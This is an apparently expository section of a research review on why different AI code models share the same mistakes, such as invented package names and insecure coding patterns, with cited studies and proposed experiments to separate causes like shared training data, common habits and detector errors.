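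The overlap in invented names varied between pairs of models, and models from the same company evidently don't always make similar mistakes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, from different companies, shared 344 of the 1,005 names that at least one of them invented (34%). Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from Anthropic, shared only 18%.

Churilov suggests two reasons why all five models might invent the same name. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a package by an informal name that every model learns, or the models may extend a naming convention to a package that does not follow it. The data do not show which explanation is right. The requests may also have contributed, since about half were based on descriptions of real packages and the models could have been guessing at the same real name. More than half of the 104 shared names were one character away from a registered package.

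Training corpora contain many examples of insecure patterns, as they do of real package names but not of invented ones. The 81% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often models share security flaws, and the overlap for common insecure patterns could easily be much greater.

### Explanations for the overlap

Developers train their models on many of the same files, so the models could learn the same mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues argue that memorisation probably isn't the main cause of the shared failures in their experiment. They would expect stronger models to reproduce memorised solutions most faithfully, but those models shared fewer failures. They also reason that a memorised solution would be correct, so it would not count as a failure.

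Their reasoning is weaker for wrong solutions, because a model can memorise those too. It also barely covers patterns that models learn from many examples without memorising any of them. Still, the main faults they found, such as slow algorithms and numbers too large for their type, don't look like copies of particular files.

Models trained on entirely different repositories could still learn the same bad habits if those habits are common among programmers. In the 1986 experiment, programmers made similar mistakes without copying each other's code, which supports this explanation.

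If models share flaws because they were trained on the same particular files, a developer could reduce the overlap by collecting different code. More code from the same kinds of programmer would not help if the flaws come from common programming habits, and the developer would have to change the balance of safe and unsafe examples. The flaws come from training data in both cases, but the developers' use of the same corpus matters only in the first.

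Models may share flaws because they learned from the same older model's answers or descend from the same base model. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier show that insecure coding patterns can pass from one model to another, but none of the comparisons above measured how much of the overlap comes from shared instruction data or ancestry.

Some indirect evidence comes from outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had guessed at random. Being from the same company added about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture added about 8. These effects are too small to explain most of the agreement.

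Relationships between models can also be hard to see from outside. Kim and colleagues found that, on another set of questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

They also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, the opposite of the result for the contest problems. The measures differ, since one counts identical wrong answers and the other counts failed tests. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. If the official answer is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right one and appear to share an error.

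When a vague request leaves the security checks to the model, different models may all write the shortest working program. This probably explains some shared flaws, but the file-server tests showed that asking for secure code doesn't reliably prevent them.

In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had models first write their own warnings about possible flaws in a task. One task was to write a web function that deletes an image whose filename the visitor supplies. The warnings reduced insecure output by only 1.9% on average, though by 12.4% for GPT-4o. A general reminder to be careful does little for a smaller model that can't identify the missing check. Warnings that named the right weakness and explained how to avoid it in that task worked better.

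The Veracode calculation shows that differences in task difficulty can by themselves produce a lot of correlation between models' flaws. But difficulty depends partly on training data. A database query with placeholders takes no more code than an unsafe one, though it could still be hard for a model that has mostly seen queries built by joining strings. Statistically controlling for difficulty could therefore also remove some of the effect of shared data. Ghanem similarly argues that if one model checks another's code and both learned the same idea of normal code, the checker tends to overlook the flaws that the other tends to write.

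Researchers usually check all the models with the same tool, so its mistakes can look like shared flaws. Suppose two models write safe code for 100 tasks, but the tool raises a false alarm on the same ten tasks for both. The researchers would count ten shared failures, though they would expect only one by chance if each model failed ten tasks independently.

An earlier version of Churilov's paper reported 127 package names that all five models had supposedly invented. When Churilov checked the names against the live registries, 26 came from correct code. Some Python packages have one name for installation and another for use inside a program, and the first check had confused the two. Because correct code looks alike whichever model writes it, the mistake inflated the apparent agreement between models.

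The choice of statistic can also make models appear to agree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasts, reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It lists shared training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible reasons. But it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned nothing in common.

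### Experiments that could separate the causes

None of the comparisons in this section varied the models' training data, so they cannot show how much of the overlap comes from shared data. A direct test would train small, matched models on corpora with no files in common and compare how often they fail together.

A researcher could split The Stack v2 into two halves, keeping each file in the same half as its copies and near-copies. Two models would train on the first half and two on the second. All four would have the same size and settings but different random starting weights. If two models trained on the same half shared more flaws than two trained on different halves, the extra overlap would come from the particular files they had in common.

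This experiment would not test the effect of common habits, because two random halves of GitHub have almost the same habits. Testing that would require changing one half, for example by replacing SQL queries built by joining strings with parameterised ones, and training new models on the repaired version. If the shared flaws then became less common in database tasks but not in file-server tasks, the examples in the data would clearly be responsible. The test should include many database tasks, so that the result doesn't depend on one familiar exercise.

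The other explanations need different changes:

| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files | Train models on the same half of a corpus or on different halves | Models from the same half share more flaws |
| Common habits | Repair one insecure pattern in one half | Fewer shared flaws on tasks that involve the pattern |
| Instruction data | Give copies of one base model different instruction sets | Shared flaws change although pretraining was identical |
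| Vague requests | State exactly which check the program needs | Most shared flaws disappear |
| Hard tasks | Ask people to do the same tasks | People fail on many of the same tasks |
| Shared detector | Confirm the flaws with working attacks | Some of the overlap disappears |

Shared flaws may have more than one cause, and the importance of each could differ between weaknesses. Missing checks on file paths may come mostly from vague requests, while weak password hashing may come more from old tutorials.

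Outsiders cannot change the training data of closed models. Ghanem suggests asking developers to disclose how much their corpora overlap, or planting harmless markers in public sources and checking which models later reproduce them. Markers could show that two developers had collected the same source, but not that the source caused a particular flaw, so they would supplement the training experiments rather than replace them.

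Measuring the correlation itself would take much less work. Veracode could count the failures that each pair of models shares, using results it presumably already has. It should do this separately for each weakness and programming language, since combining them would produce the false correlation described above. With only 20 tasks per weakness, the results for many pairs would be uncertain, but with more than 150 models, a consistent pattern should still be visible.
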